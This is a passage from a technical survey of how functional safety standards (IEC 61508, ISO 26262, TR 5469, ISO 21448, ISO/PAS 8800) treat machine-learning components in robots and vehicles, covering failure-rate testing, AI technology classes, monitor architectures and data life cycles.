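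Another remedy is to collect the new cases and retrain on them. The committee considers this necessary for systems in open environments such as public roads, but each retraining produces a component whose failure rate nobody has yet measured.

### Thirty million hours without a failure

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a component meets the upper limit of SIL 3 takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure. If one such failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours, and after two it rises to 63 million. For the other levels, the failure-free hours change in proportion to the limit:

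| Level | Upper limit, dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine | Machines needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 890 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 8,900 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 89,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 890,000 |

The last column matters for makers that update their software often. If a company releases a new version every two weeks, a thousand machines running day and night collect 336,000 hours on each version, enough to support a SIL 1 claim but nothing stricter. To combine hours from different versions, the company must argue that the changes did not make the component more dangerous. Engineers can try to confine that argument to the modules they changed in a programmed component, but they have no such boundary in a retrained network.

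Besides unchanged software and realistic test conditions, the calculation assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate and that someone notices every dangerous one. The independence assumption is particularly weak. A thousand cars in one sunny city encounter much the same conditions, so their hours provide less information than the same number of independent hours would. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". Software that fails unacceptably often may still be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests.

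### How much of the existing standards carries over

Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual units of software. They assumed that a learned component would replace one unit within a conventional program. Some techniques work unchanged. In fault injection, for instance, testers can break links in a network or alter its weights at random. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together. About 40 percent of the unit-level techniques do not apply at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent in a network. The techniques that the standard highly recommends and that work unchanged mostly belong to the lower ASILs, the automotive integrity levels, where safety depends less on them.

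A year later Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, but with a model that people can interpret, 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, the figures are 26 and 97 percent. A camera-based pedestrian detector usually lacks both a specification and an interpretable model, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods should remain. They also assessed the standard's process requirements, with these results among others:

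| Requirement in ISO 26262 | Assessment for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Fault tolerance in the architecture | Applies, with variations |
| Testing in conditions like those in service | Applies, and matters more |
| Complete specification of software safety requirements | Applies in part; needs a partial specification plus data requirements |
| Verification of each software unit | Applies, but depends heavily on interpretability |
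| Measures of how much code the tests execute | Do not apply directly; other measures can serve the same purpose |
| Coding guidelines and design principles | Mostly do not apply |

They proposed 12 new requirements to fill the gaps, including some for data collection, model selection and training. One would allow machine learning only where a conventional program could not acceptably do the job.

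Radlak and colleagues object that these counts show which techniques a developer can use but little about how well they work. Boundary value analysis, in which testers try inputs on either side of a limit, is an example. Salay and colleagues list it as directly applicable, but Morikawa and Matsubara say it cannot be applied to learned components. For images, Morikawa and Matsubara's view is more convincing, because nobody knows in advance where the boundary between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" lies.

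*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) compared published testing methods with the life cycle in IEC 61508-3, the software part of the parent standard. The main activities, including module testing, integration and verification, remain valid for neural networks, but most need new techniques. The IEC 61508 table entry that Morikawa and Matsubara cite advises only against using AI to correct faults, because the system would reconfigure itself while running. Engineers, including Radlak and colleagues, sometimes cite the standard as advising against AI altogether.

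Critics of the standards have proposed replacing the fixed lists of techniques with arguments tailored to each product. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, recommend this for machinery, whose European safety standards did not cover machine learning for safety-relevant behaviour. In its guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), the IET, a British engineering body, likewise expects "alternative safety arguments" to fill the gap between AI and conventional good practice.

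### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies committee, which reviewed knowledge up to the end of 2024, accepted most of the argument's premises. It found that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. It called for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering, and for new standards, regulations and test methods, but it did not conclude that engineers should keep learned components out of safety-critical systems.

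The committee's best-known comparison is between the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading vision model on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and a required error rate of 10⁻⁹. The committee considers the gap too wide for existing machine learning methods to close alone. Even a model with 99.9 percent accuracy would have an error rate a million times too high. But the two figures measure different things. ImageNet errors are counted per image, while IEC 61508 sets limits on dangerous failures per hour or per demand and assigns no failure rate to software. A car's camera records the same pedestrian many times, and one wrong label may do no harm. The required rate also varies. A SIL 1 function that acts rarely may fail on up to one demand in ten, and the model's 3 percent error rate would meet that limit if the benchmark's mistakes were equivalent to failures on demand.

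The committee's proposals for development are more useful than this comparison. Developers would divide the operating conditions into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, so that good results on common cases could not hide poor results on rare ones. A separate team would collect its own test data. Each component would also have to report its uncertainty accurately. If a component gave a 99 percent probability that a pedestrian would go to one of several places, such predictions would have to be right 99 percent of the time. The vehicle could then slow down whenever a component was unsure.

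### Four objections

**Conventional software has no measured failure rate either.** Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, so measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and does little to reveal design faults. Hardly any SIL 3 program would qualify if its maker had to test it for 30 million hours, so being unable to run such a test cannot by itself disqualify a learned component. For conventional software, evidence from specifications, reviews and traceability compensates for the missing measurement. A learned component lacks a specification and readable code, so much of this evidence is unavailable for it. The industry's confidence in the conventional evidence rests largely on experience and judgement, but that experience covers decades of service.

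**Large fleets accumulate operating hours quickly.** Ten thousand vehicles driving eight hours a day would accumulate 30 million hours in just over a year, and operators of driverless taxis already publish crash data. Such records can show how safe a fleet has been, but much of the evidence arrives only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Frequent software updates and repeated driving in similar conditions also weaken the evidence.

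Bayesian statistics can reduce the testing hours needed by counting other evidence. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a component fails once in 100 million hours, and otherwise expects it to fail once in a million. About 750,000 hours without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence to 95 percent. If the worse possibility were one failure in 5 million hours, it would take about 3.9 million hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that strong prior confidence could make the testing of autonomous vehicles feasible. But *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that for extremely low failure rates the other evidence would have to be very strong, and for a learned component that is the evidence in dispute. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allowed for tests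 that resemble one another and found that testing may be futile without enough initial confidence. In some of its scenarios, a record with no failures gave less confidence than a record with a few.

**The safety claim can rest on a simple monitor instead of the learned component.** Many warehouse robots, for example, have a laser scanner that can stop the machine independently. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that in such designs the SIL applies to the independent device and not to the learned component. Where this approach works, it is the best answer to the argument, because it makes most of the five premises irrelevant. It requires a condition that engineers can specify and a safe response. "Detect any obstacle within 10 metres" is such a condition, and Salay and Czarnecki note that it covers pedestrians without having to define them. A slow warehouse robot can stop for every obstacle,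 but a car on a motorway cannot safely brake hard for every plastic bag. A monitor that has to recognise the bag has the same problem as the learned component.

**A learned component may be safer than what it replaces.** The National Academies committee found that machine learning matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, and no one assigns a SIL to a human driver. For perception, there may also be no conventional program good enough to use instead. Suppose a camera system brakes for 95 percent of the pedestrians whom a driver fails to notice. It could prevent many deaths while falling far short of SIL 3, and more people would die if a rule kept it off the road. But the benefit depends on drivers staying as careful as before. Salay and colleagues warn that drivers may stop paying attention if they believe the automation is more capable than it is. If the system made drivers overlook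 twenty times as many pedestrians, its benefit would disappear.

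## Classes of AI technology: ISO/IEC TR 5469, TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508

The functional safety committees have responded to these difficulties by sorting AI technology into three classes, according to how far engineers can justify it with known methods. The classes appeared in the 2024 technical report TR 5469, and IEC is now writing them into the third edition of IEC 61508. A component's class will largely determine whether its maker can use the new edition.

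### The "not recommended" entry of 2010

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI only for fault correction. ISO/IEC gives the entry's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The entry is in a table of software architecture techniques, next to other ways for a running program to cope with faults, such as retrying a failed operation. It is under review for the third edition.

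Even with the narrow wording, a person detector based on machine learning was not easy to approve. As late as 2024, ISO/IEC observed that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly forbade it.

### Three classes of technology

SC 42, the joint AI committee, prepared TR 5469 together with a task force from the IEC team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508, as Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, explain. This link helps to account for the speed with which the classes reached the draft standard. ISO/IEC defines them as follows:

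- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not work, and developers cannot identify methods that would fill the gap.

Some learned software belongs to class I. Suppose a robot maker uses test runs to learn how stopping distance depends on speed and load, and the result is a formula with three coefficients. Engineers can compare each coefficient with the physics of braking, correct it if necessary and then treat the formula like other engineering knowledge. Nobody can do this with the millions of parameters in a typical image network, so such a network is class II at best.

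Each element of a component has its own class. The mathematical libraries that run a neural network are ordinary code, which engineers can review under IEC 61508-3, so they are class I. The trained model that runs on them is more likely to be class II or III. ISO/IEC reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3 on this basis and finds, for example, that coding standards apply to the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model.

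### Usage levels and the grid

The second half of the scheme concerns what the AI does. ISO/IEC distinguishes six usage levels, illustrated here with a warehouse robot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A network looks for signs that a sensor is wearing out |
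| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the protective stop |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | An AI tool writes code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner changes how often the robot has to stop for people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An isolated program counts stock |

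Combining the levels with the classes gives a grid, which has the same contents for every level from A1 to C:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | An "appropriate set of requirements" | No suitable methods known |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The grid also restricts when a component may learn. At levels A1 to C, it may learn only during development, so the maker has to freeze the model before deployment. At level D, it may keep learning in service.

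For class II, the grid does not list the "appropriate set of requirements", which may differ between a network that triggers an emergency stop and one that only monitors a sensor. Developers have to work out the requirements from existing principles of risk reduction and the methods that TR 5469 surveys. The committee could not go further because a technical report cannot contain requirements.

### From training data to acceptance criteria

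To help developers find the missing evidence, ISO/IEC divides building and running a model into three stages, following what it calls the "three-stage realization principle". The first stage is acquiring data. The second is "knowledge induction", which includes training and any contributions from human experts. In the third, the finished model processes inputs and produces outputs.

At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, such as robustness or verifiability. They break each property down into questions, find methods to answer them, and set criteria for accepting the results. Finally, they combine the criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

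One of ISO/IEC's examples is a neural network that processes camera images in an automated vehicle. Developers specify the kinds of road, weather and object the training data must include, and how to label the images. Two people might label every image independently, with a third checking a random 10 percent. For the outputs of a robot's network, developers define a correct answer and measure errors in single pixels, whole images, sequences and the full data set. They also decide what will count as enough before testing begins.

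The hazard analysis determines what the test data must contain. If a robot might hit someone crouching behind a pallet, the developers check that their test set has enough images of crouching people, and that the images are varied enough and show the clothing and lighting the robot will encounter. The network's answers should also stay the same when an image changes slightly.

This procedure substitutes for part of the specification that a learned component lacks, and an assessor can check whether developers followed it. But ISO/IEC acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

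### Designs that tolerate a wrong answer

ISO/IEC prefers an architecture that tolerates failures to one that depends only on better AI. It describes three designs, which a maker can use separately or together.

**Switching to a conventional channel.** A monitor checks the learned component and hands control to a simpler back-up when something seems wrong. The back-up may be a conventional controller or just a switch that cuts the power. The monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data, whether an output lies within known limits, or whether the network's confidence score is high enough. The confidence score is a weak signal, because classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". A sensitive monitor also causes false alarms. If a camera takes ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects one in a thousand, the robot will stop every 100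 seconds on average, which gives its owner a reason to switch the monitor off.

**Supervision within safe limits.** Here the learned component stays in charge, but a conventional function restricts what it may command. A fixed limit is often too crude. Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed *v* is

0.3*v* + *v*²/2

which is about 1.6 metres at 1.5 metres per second, but less than 0.3 metres at 0.5 metres per second. A rule that the robot must brake for anything within 1 metre would be too late for a fast robot and would hold up a slow one for no reason. A better supervisor compares the stopping distance with the free distance *d* ahead:

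*h* = *d* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/2

The limiter allows only commands that keep *h* at zero or above, so the robot can always stop before a stationary obstacle. Control engineers call *h* a barrier function. This mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot measures *d* correctly and brakes as well as the engineers assumed, which it may not do on a wet floor. ISO/IEC warns that if the limits are too strict, the learned component may do little more than imitate the limiter, in which case there is no point in using a learned component.

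**Diverse redundancy** means that several learned components do the same job and the system combines their answers. In their 2022 slides, Egawa and Mariani presented this as the option for cases with neither a safe back-up nor a known safe limit. Its value depends on whether the components make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 100, and the robot stops if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person one time in 10,000. But if the second detector misses a tenth of the people the first misses, the rate rises to one in 1,000.

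ISO/IEC suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI to make shared mistakes less likely. This may not be enough, because small changes to an image that cause errors in one network often cause errors in another with a different architecture. Developers therefore have to test for shared failures and cannot assume that different designs fail independently.

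### The warehouse robot in the grid

Suppose the robot's only protection is a neural network that detects people in camera images and triggers a stop. The network is part of a safety function and acts automatically, so its usage level is A1. If the maker can find adequate methods for each property the network needs, the network is class II, and the maker has to freeze it and meet an appropriate set of requirements. The motor controls and other conventional parts follow existing standards. One ISO/IEC example assigns A1 and class II to a similar robot, although its network estimates distances and does not have to recognise people.

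Now the maker adds a conventional laser scanner, which stops the robot whenever anything comes within a set distance. The network only helps plan the route and slow the robot near people. It is no longer part of the safety function, but it still affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot. ISO/IEC gives this kind of effect as its example of level C.

The maker would prefer level D, where the network can keep learning in the warehouse and its class does not matter. To argue for D, the maker would run the network on a separate computer, or isolate it in software, so that it cannot interfere with the stop. The maker could also design the scanner's safety function for a robot that ignores people completely, so that a network failure would never put more demand on the scanner than the design assumed. An assessor might still insist on level C, because the network changes how often people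 come close to the robot. That would rule out a class III network, since the grid has no known methods for class III at level C.

A small design change can make the network part of the safety function again, at level A1. Robots sometimes have to approach a shelf or charging station more closely than the scanner would normally allow, so the maker might let the network shrink the scanner's stop zone when it detects no people nearby. If the network then misses someone, the robot may not stop in time.

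### When the monitor also has to perceive

The laser scanner avoids the network's problem because it only measures distance, but many safety scanners sweep only one horizontal plane near the floor, so they may miss an outstretched arm or a load that sticks out from a shelf. A manufacturer that wants to cover those cases with cameras may need a learned component again.

Other monitors depend on the component they are supposed to check. Suppose a conventional supervisor limits the robot's speed according to the distance to the nearest person, but gets that distance from the network. If the network misses the person, the supervisor will allow full speed. The robot could then hit someone even if engineers had proved every line of the supervisor's code correct. The supervisor therefore needs its own source of information about the hazard as well as independent code.

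ISO/IEC allows the monitor to use AI, but developers then have to consider whether it is independent enough of the main component. The monitor triggers the safe response, so under the definitions in TR 5469 it belongs at level A1 and has to be classified separately. To that extent, using AI in the monitor only moves the problem of assuring an AI component from one place to another. It can also make the problem smaller if the monitor has an easier task than the component it checks. For instance, deciding whether a camera image is too dark or blurred to use is easier than finding every person in it, and developers can define and test that task more thoroughly.

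The benefit is less clear when the monitor has to recognise unfamiliar situations. ISO/IEC notes that simple limits on inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the inputs are as complex as images. One alternative it mentions is to train a smaller network on the main network's outputs and use it to predict how far those outputs can be trusted. But the smaller network may fail on the same inputs as the main one, and developers would have to show that it does not.

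### What the third edition changes

IEC put out for comment a draft of IEC 61508-1, the general part of the standard. The draft applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440. IEC lists definitions of the classes among the main changes to Part 4.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 left open whether a maker could use the standard for a learned component in a safety function. Under the new edition, a maker would be able to do so if the component is class I or II. For class II, this depends on TS 22440, which is a technical specification and so has a lower status than a full standard.

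Like TR 5469, TS 22440 is to cover AI used inside a safety function, AI protected by a conventional safety function, and AI used as a development tool. BSI, the British standards body, also lists general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system among its topics. A participant in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, an October 2025 discussion on the safety engineers' mailing list, described the direction of TS 22440 as bringing functional safety management to AI developers. The participant complained of people who put data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, and wanted them to manage requirements and configurations and prove that their concept is valid.

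Neither document is ready. The public records for the first five parts of IEC 61508 show no published third edition:

| Part of IEC 61508 | Latest recorded stage of the third edition |
|---|---|
| 1, general requirements | Vote on the committee draft closed on 9 May 2025 |
| 2, hardware and systems | Final text registered for approval on 29 May 2026 |
| 3, software | Vote on the committee draft closed on 16 May 2025 |
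| 4, definitions | Vote on the committee draft closed on 9 May 2025 |
| 5, methods for setting SILs | Final vote listed as closing on 13 November 2026 |

Some catalogue entries for the European version, including the one for IEC's Part 1, gave publication dates in September 2026 but still listed it as unpublished. The 61508 Association's estimate of early 2027 is more plausible.

TS 22440 seems to be further behind. ISO/IEC registered Part 3 as a new project in May 2024, and it was still a committee draft in April 2026. The current stages of Parts 1 and 2 are less clear. Manufacturers need Part 1 most because it contains the requirements. If IEC publishes the new edition of IEC 61508 first, a manufacturer with a class II component will have a standard that applies only in combination with an unpublished document.

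### What remains for class III

The draft scope of Part 1 neither states that the standard applies to class III software nor prohibits such software. Part 3 should settle the matter for software, but the scope IEC published for comment mentions classes II and III in an incomplete sentence that does not state what applies to them.

A maker with a class III component therefore has three options. It can isolate the component at level D and rely on a conventional safety function. It can simplify the component or narrow its task until known methods are sufficient for it to qualify as class II. Or it can argue for the component's safety without claiming compliance with IEC 61508. This last option is lawful where the standard is voluntary, but difficult where regulators use the standard as their benchmark.

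In a note to the draft, IEC explains that safety integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A chip maker could therefore correctly advertise a processor as suitable for SIL 3 functions and sell it to run a class III network. This is not a real fourth possibility, because the claim would cover faults in the processor but not the network's ability to recognise people.

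Excluding class III from safety functions is reasonable as long as nobody knows how to show that class III technology reduces risk enough. The exclusion may also keep out some components that would save lives. The participant in the mailing-list discussion could imagine one day having to defend a decision *not* to use AI that would have prevented an accident.

### Who decides the class

ISO/IEC provides a flowchart for choosing a class but does not specify who chooses. The maker will probably propose a class, and the functional safety assessor will accept or reject it. The maker has a strong incentive to propose class II, since class III rules out every usage level except D.

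The definitions leave much room for disagreement. A component is class II if its developers can identify methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", so its class depends on how much risk reduction the function needs. A person detector that misses one person in 500 might be good enough for a SIL 1 function that rarely has to act, but far too unreliable for SIL 3. The same network could therefore be class II in one machine and class III in another. An unchanged network could also move from class III to class II if researchers developed a better way to test it.

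A class is therefore a conclusion about a component in a particular use, and a certificate that said "class II" without giving the use, the SIL and the evidence would be nearly meaningless. ISO/IEC's examples show how much judgement is involved. For the warehouse robot, TR 5469 analyses one property at one stage, the verifiability of the outputs, and then states that the same analysis applies to the others and that the network is class II. It doesn't give the network's error rate or the number of test images. That is acceptable in an illustration, but an assessor who accepted the same reasoning for a real robot would be approving a list of methods without knowing whether they had worked.

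### Large neural networks

The definitions don't exclude neural networks because of their size, so a large one can in principle be class II. In its automotive example, ISO/IEC rates a deep network for camera perception as class II at level A1.

The difficulty grows as the requirements get stricter. ISO/IEC lists robustness techniques for three levels of strictness. At the lowest level, developers can use common training methods that discourage a network from memorising its data. At the highest, the techniques include training methods with formal checks and calculating the "maximum safe radius", the largest change to an input that leaves the network's answer the same. But TR 5469 describes extending formal robustness guarantees to large networks as a continuing challenge. The strongest evidence is therefore hardest to obtain for the large networks that makers most want to use for complicated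 scenes. ISO/IEC advises developers to prefer smaller models where these meet the other objectives.

The available evidence also depends on who trained the network. Many developers start from a model trained by another company. The robot maker can test such a model's outputs as thoroughly as those of its own, but it may know little about how the other company collected and labelled the original data. It would then lack much of the evidence for the first two of the three stages. Unless the supplier provides that evidence or the maker can compensate for its absence, the case for class II will rest almost entirely on testing the finished model.

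## Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers have their own standards for learned software, which do not use the classes from TR 5469. These standards are based on the distinction between a car that has a fault and a car that works as built but is dangerous.

Suppose an automated car is driving through a town on carnival night and does not brake when someone in an inflatable dinosaur costume steps off the kerb. Investigators find that the lens was clean, the processor calculated correctly, the code had no bugs, and the network's weights were the ones the developers had tested and released. The network labelled the person a balloon because its training images included nobody dressed that way. Replacing the camera and the computer would not help, and every other car of the same model would make the same mistake.

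Engineers call this kind of shortfall a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, if the developers never considered costumes when they described what the network had to detect, or in performance, if they listed costumes but the network still cannot recognise them reliably. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, such as a memory error that alters one of the network's weights.

The boundary is not always this clear. Suppose the training set did include people in dinosaur costumes, but a bug in the labelling tool marked them as balloons. The car would behave the same way, but an engineer would call this a systematic error because a step in development went wrong. The boundary is different in IEC 61508, which counts a gap in the specification as a cause of systematic failure. The classification matters less under PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers insufficient outputs, systematic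 errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI elements.

### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, after its subtitle. It applies to functions that need a correct picture of their surroundings to be safe, especially emergency braking and driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. It sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas:

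| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian in ordinary clothes crosses in daylight, and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developers know it |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered a pedestrian on stilts, but the car would stop | Nobody has considered a dinosaur costume, and the car would not stop |

A triggering condition is whatever in a scenario sets off the hazardous behaviour, such as the costume in the carnival example. The insufficiency was in every car of that model from the start, but it did no harm until a car encountered the costume. Conditions can also combine, so a network might recognise the costume at noon but miss it at dusk. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because a Level 2 system seems to be driving well.

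The work under ISO 21448 runs in a cycle:

1. Engineers describe the function, its sensors and its operational design domain (ODD).
2. They identify the harm the function could cause while working as designed, and decide how much risk they will accept.
3. They look for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. They change the design. They might add a radar, retrain the network, or exclude some roads or weather from the ODD.
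5. They test the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones with long road trials and varied simulations.
6. They judge whether the remaining risk meets the limit they set, and release the function if it does.
7. They monitor it in service and return to an earlier step when they find a new hazard.

Design changes shrink the known hazardous area. The unknown hazardous area shrinks when engineers discover a scenario in it, which then becomes a known hazard they can work on. A design change can also create a new hazard. For example, if developers add a thousand pictures of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes to the training set, the network may start to misclassify balloons as people, and the car may then brake hard for a balloon on a motorway.

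### Arguing about scenarios nobody has thought of

Engineers can estimate how often unforeseen scenarios cause dangerous failures in total, even though they can't list those scenarios. Suppose a company will accept one dangerous failure to detect a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres. By the same arithmetic as for operating hours, 30 million kilometres without such a failure would make the company 95 percent confident that it meets the limit, whatever the remaining causes are. This holds only if the test driving resembles the driving in service, and a fleet that tests from March to September, for example, will encounter few pedestrians in Halloween costumes.

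How much testing can reduce a car's error rate also depends on how many different causes the errors have. Suppose 10 unusual conditions can each cause a car to make an error, and each occurs once in 100,000 kilometres. Together they cause one error every 10,000 kilometres. A test of a million kilometres will encounter each condition about ten times, and once engineers have fixed all 10, the problem is nearly gone. If there are instead 10,000 such conditions, each occurring once in 100 million kilometres, the error rate is the same. But the same test finds only about 100 of them, and fixing those lowers the rate by just 1 percent.

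Engineers can tell these two situations apart from the test records, because almost every oddity appears many times in the first, while nearly all of the 100 appear exactly once in the second. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the distance driven to approximate the rate at which new kinds will appear. Here the rate is about one new kind every 10,000 kilometres. If it stays high as testing continues, the company has not found most of its hazards and should not release the car, however many it has fixed. The estimate does not measure how severely the next new kind could injure someone.

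Testing before release will leave some hazards undiscovered. Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant, which testers can try in only some of the weather and road markings it will encounter. The company therefore has to keep looking for hazards after release, for instance with the monitors that Ullrich and colleagues describe, which compare what a system encounters in operation with its training data.

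A company can therefore argue that unknown hazards are rare enough in total and that it will learn of the remaining ones soon enough to act. The second claim is easy to overestimate, because the company receives no report when a car fails to detect a costumed pedestrian but happens to drive past without hitting them. To find such cases, the company has to compare the camera's output with another sensor's or have people review recordings.

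### How PAS 8800 attaches to the older standards

ISO 21448 contains a short annex on machine learning, but most of the standard concerns the function as a whole. 陳 (2025) notes in a Taiwanese briefing, *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介*, that ISO 21448 lacks complete measures for failures of AI systems. ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill this gap. The 172-page document concentrates on machine learning but leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

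Under PAS 8800, developers use adapted clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions in an AI system and an extended version of the ISO 21448 approach for functional insufficiencies. PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance and does not need to perceive the road. Where ISO 26262 alone is enough for an AI technology, ISO treats that case as equivalent to class I in TR 5469.

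ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers do that for the whole vehicle under other standards and pass the resulting safety requirements to the AI developers. If the engineers overlooked people in the road, following ISO/PAS 8800 would not correct the omission.

### From the vehicle's requirement to the network's

Developers must first turn a requirement on the vehicle into AI safety requirements, which they can test on the network. They have to define the range of inputs, limit the insufficient outputs, and choose metrics and thresholds.

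The choice of metric can decide whether the requirement protects anyone. Suppose the car can tolerate losing sight of a pedestrian for less than half a second, and the engineers allow a longer loss in one encounter out of 100,000. The camera takes ten images a second, so the network must not miss the person in five images in a row. If it misses a person in a fraction *q* of images, and the misses are independent, the requirement is

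*q*⁵ ≤ 1/100,000

which gives *q* ≤ 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten would apparently be good enough. But misses are not independent. A network that takes the dinosaur for a balloon in one image will probably do so in the next four. In the worst case, the same 10 percent miss rate means that the network never sees one pedestrian in ten. The developers therefore need a threshold for whole encounters, and separate thresholds for unusual clothing, darkness and other difficult conditions.

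Next they choose the type of AI and the measures around it, such as a second sensor or a check on the network's output. Wäschle and colleagues doubt that a conventional program could supervise a network that plans the car's path, because there are too many different ways to plan one. An AI that controls a clutch is easier to supervise, because a conventional program sets the permitted pressure and the AI optimises comfort and wear within it.

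### The data life cycle and the causes of errors

PAS 8800 gives data sets a life cycle of their own, much like the one that ISO 26262 gives to hardware and software. It has seven stages. A developer worried about costumes might go through them as follows:

| Stage | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| Safety analysis | Work out which gaps or labelling errors could make the network miss people |
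| Requirements | Demand images of people whose outline their clothing hides |
| Design | Decide how many images to collect, in what light, and how to label them |
| Implementation | Photograph carnivals, add simulated scenes and label everything |
| Verification | Check that the finished set meets the requirements |
| Validation | Check that the set suits the streets where the cars will drive |
| Maintenance | Add new cases from the fleet and correct old labels |

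Verification and validation catch different errors in a dataset. A dataset may pass verification because it contains all 5,000 required costume images, but it should fail validation if every image comes from one carnival in one city.

ISO also proposes a causal model, which traces a hazard at the vehicle back through the AI system's wrong output to its root causes. The dinosaur accident could have several root causes. The data requirements may have omitted costumes, or the photographers may have worked only in summer. The network may have been too small to learn such a rare shape, and the test set may have had the same gap as the training set, so testing didn't reveal the problem. Each cause needs a different remedy. A developer who only adds dinosaur pictures may leave the real cause in place, and the system could then fail on another unusual shape, such as a person carrying a mattress.

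After training, the developers test the AI component, integrate it and validate the complete AI system against its safety requirements, using both simulation and physical tests. They must also justify trusting the software frameworks they used for training. Once the cars are on the road, the company collects field data and assesses new risks. Where necessary, it retrains and revalidates the network, then redeploys it after a new approval.

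### An assurance argument without a pass mark

All of this supports an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence shows that the AI system is safe enough in its vehicle. The argument combines measured results with qualitative reasoning and must state the context in which it applies. Someone must evaluate it before release, and the company must re-examine it periodically while the cars are in use.

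PAS 8800 includes an annex of typical performance metrics and discusses quantitative targets, but it sets no general pass mark. Developers decide for each project how many pedestrians a network may miss, how many images a data set needs and how many kilometres of test driving are enough. ISO explains that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would ensure an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for a single document to cover.

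Two makers could follow PAS 8800 equally carefully and arrive at different limits. One might accept one missed pedestrian in 1,000 encounters and rely on radar to detect those its camera misses, while the other has only a camera and accepts one in 100,000. Both choices may be sound. But a third maker with only a camera might also choose one in 1,000, and an assessor who objected would have to challenge that maker's reasoning, because ISO gives no figure to cite.

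### ISO/TS 5083 and the complete driving system

PAS 8800 covers AI elements in any kind of road vehicle function. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems (ADS). ISO describes Annex B of ISO/TS 5083 as an application of PAS 8800 to automated driving. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists the annex under the title "Safety and cybersecurity for AI".

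For a driverless car, a developer would use the documents together:

| Document | What it covers | Its use in the costume example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Rules out a broken camera or a software bug |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a malfunction | Identifies unusual outlines as a triggering condition |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in safety-related functions | Sets requirements for the network and its data |
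| ISO/TS 5083 | The complete ADS | Shows that the whole car avoids the pedestrian |

### One incident in 10,000 hours

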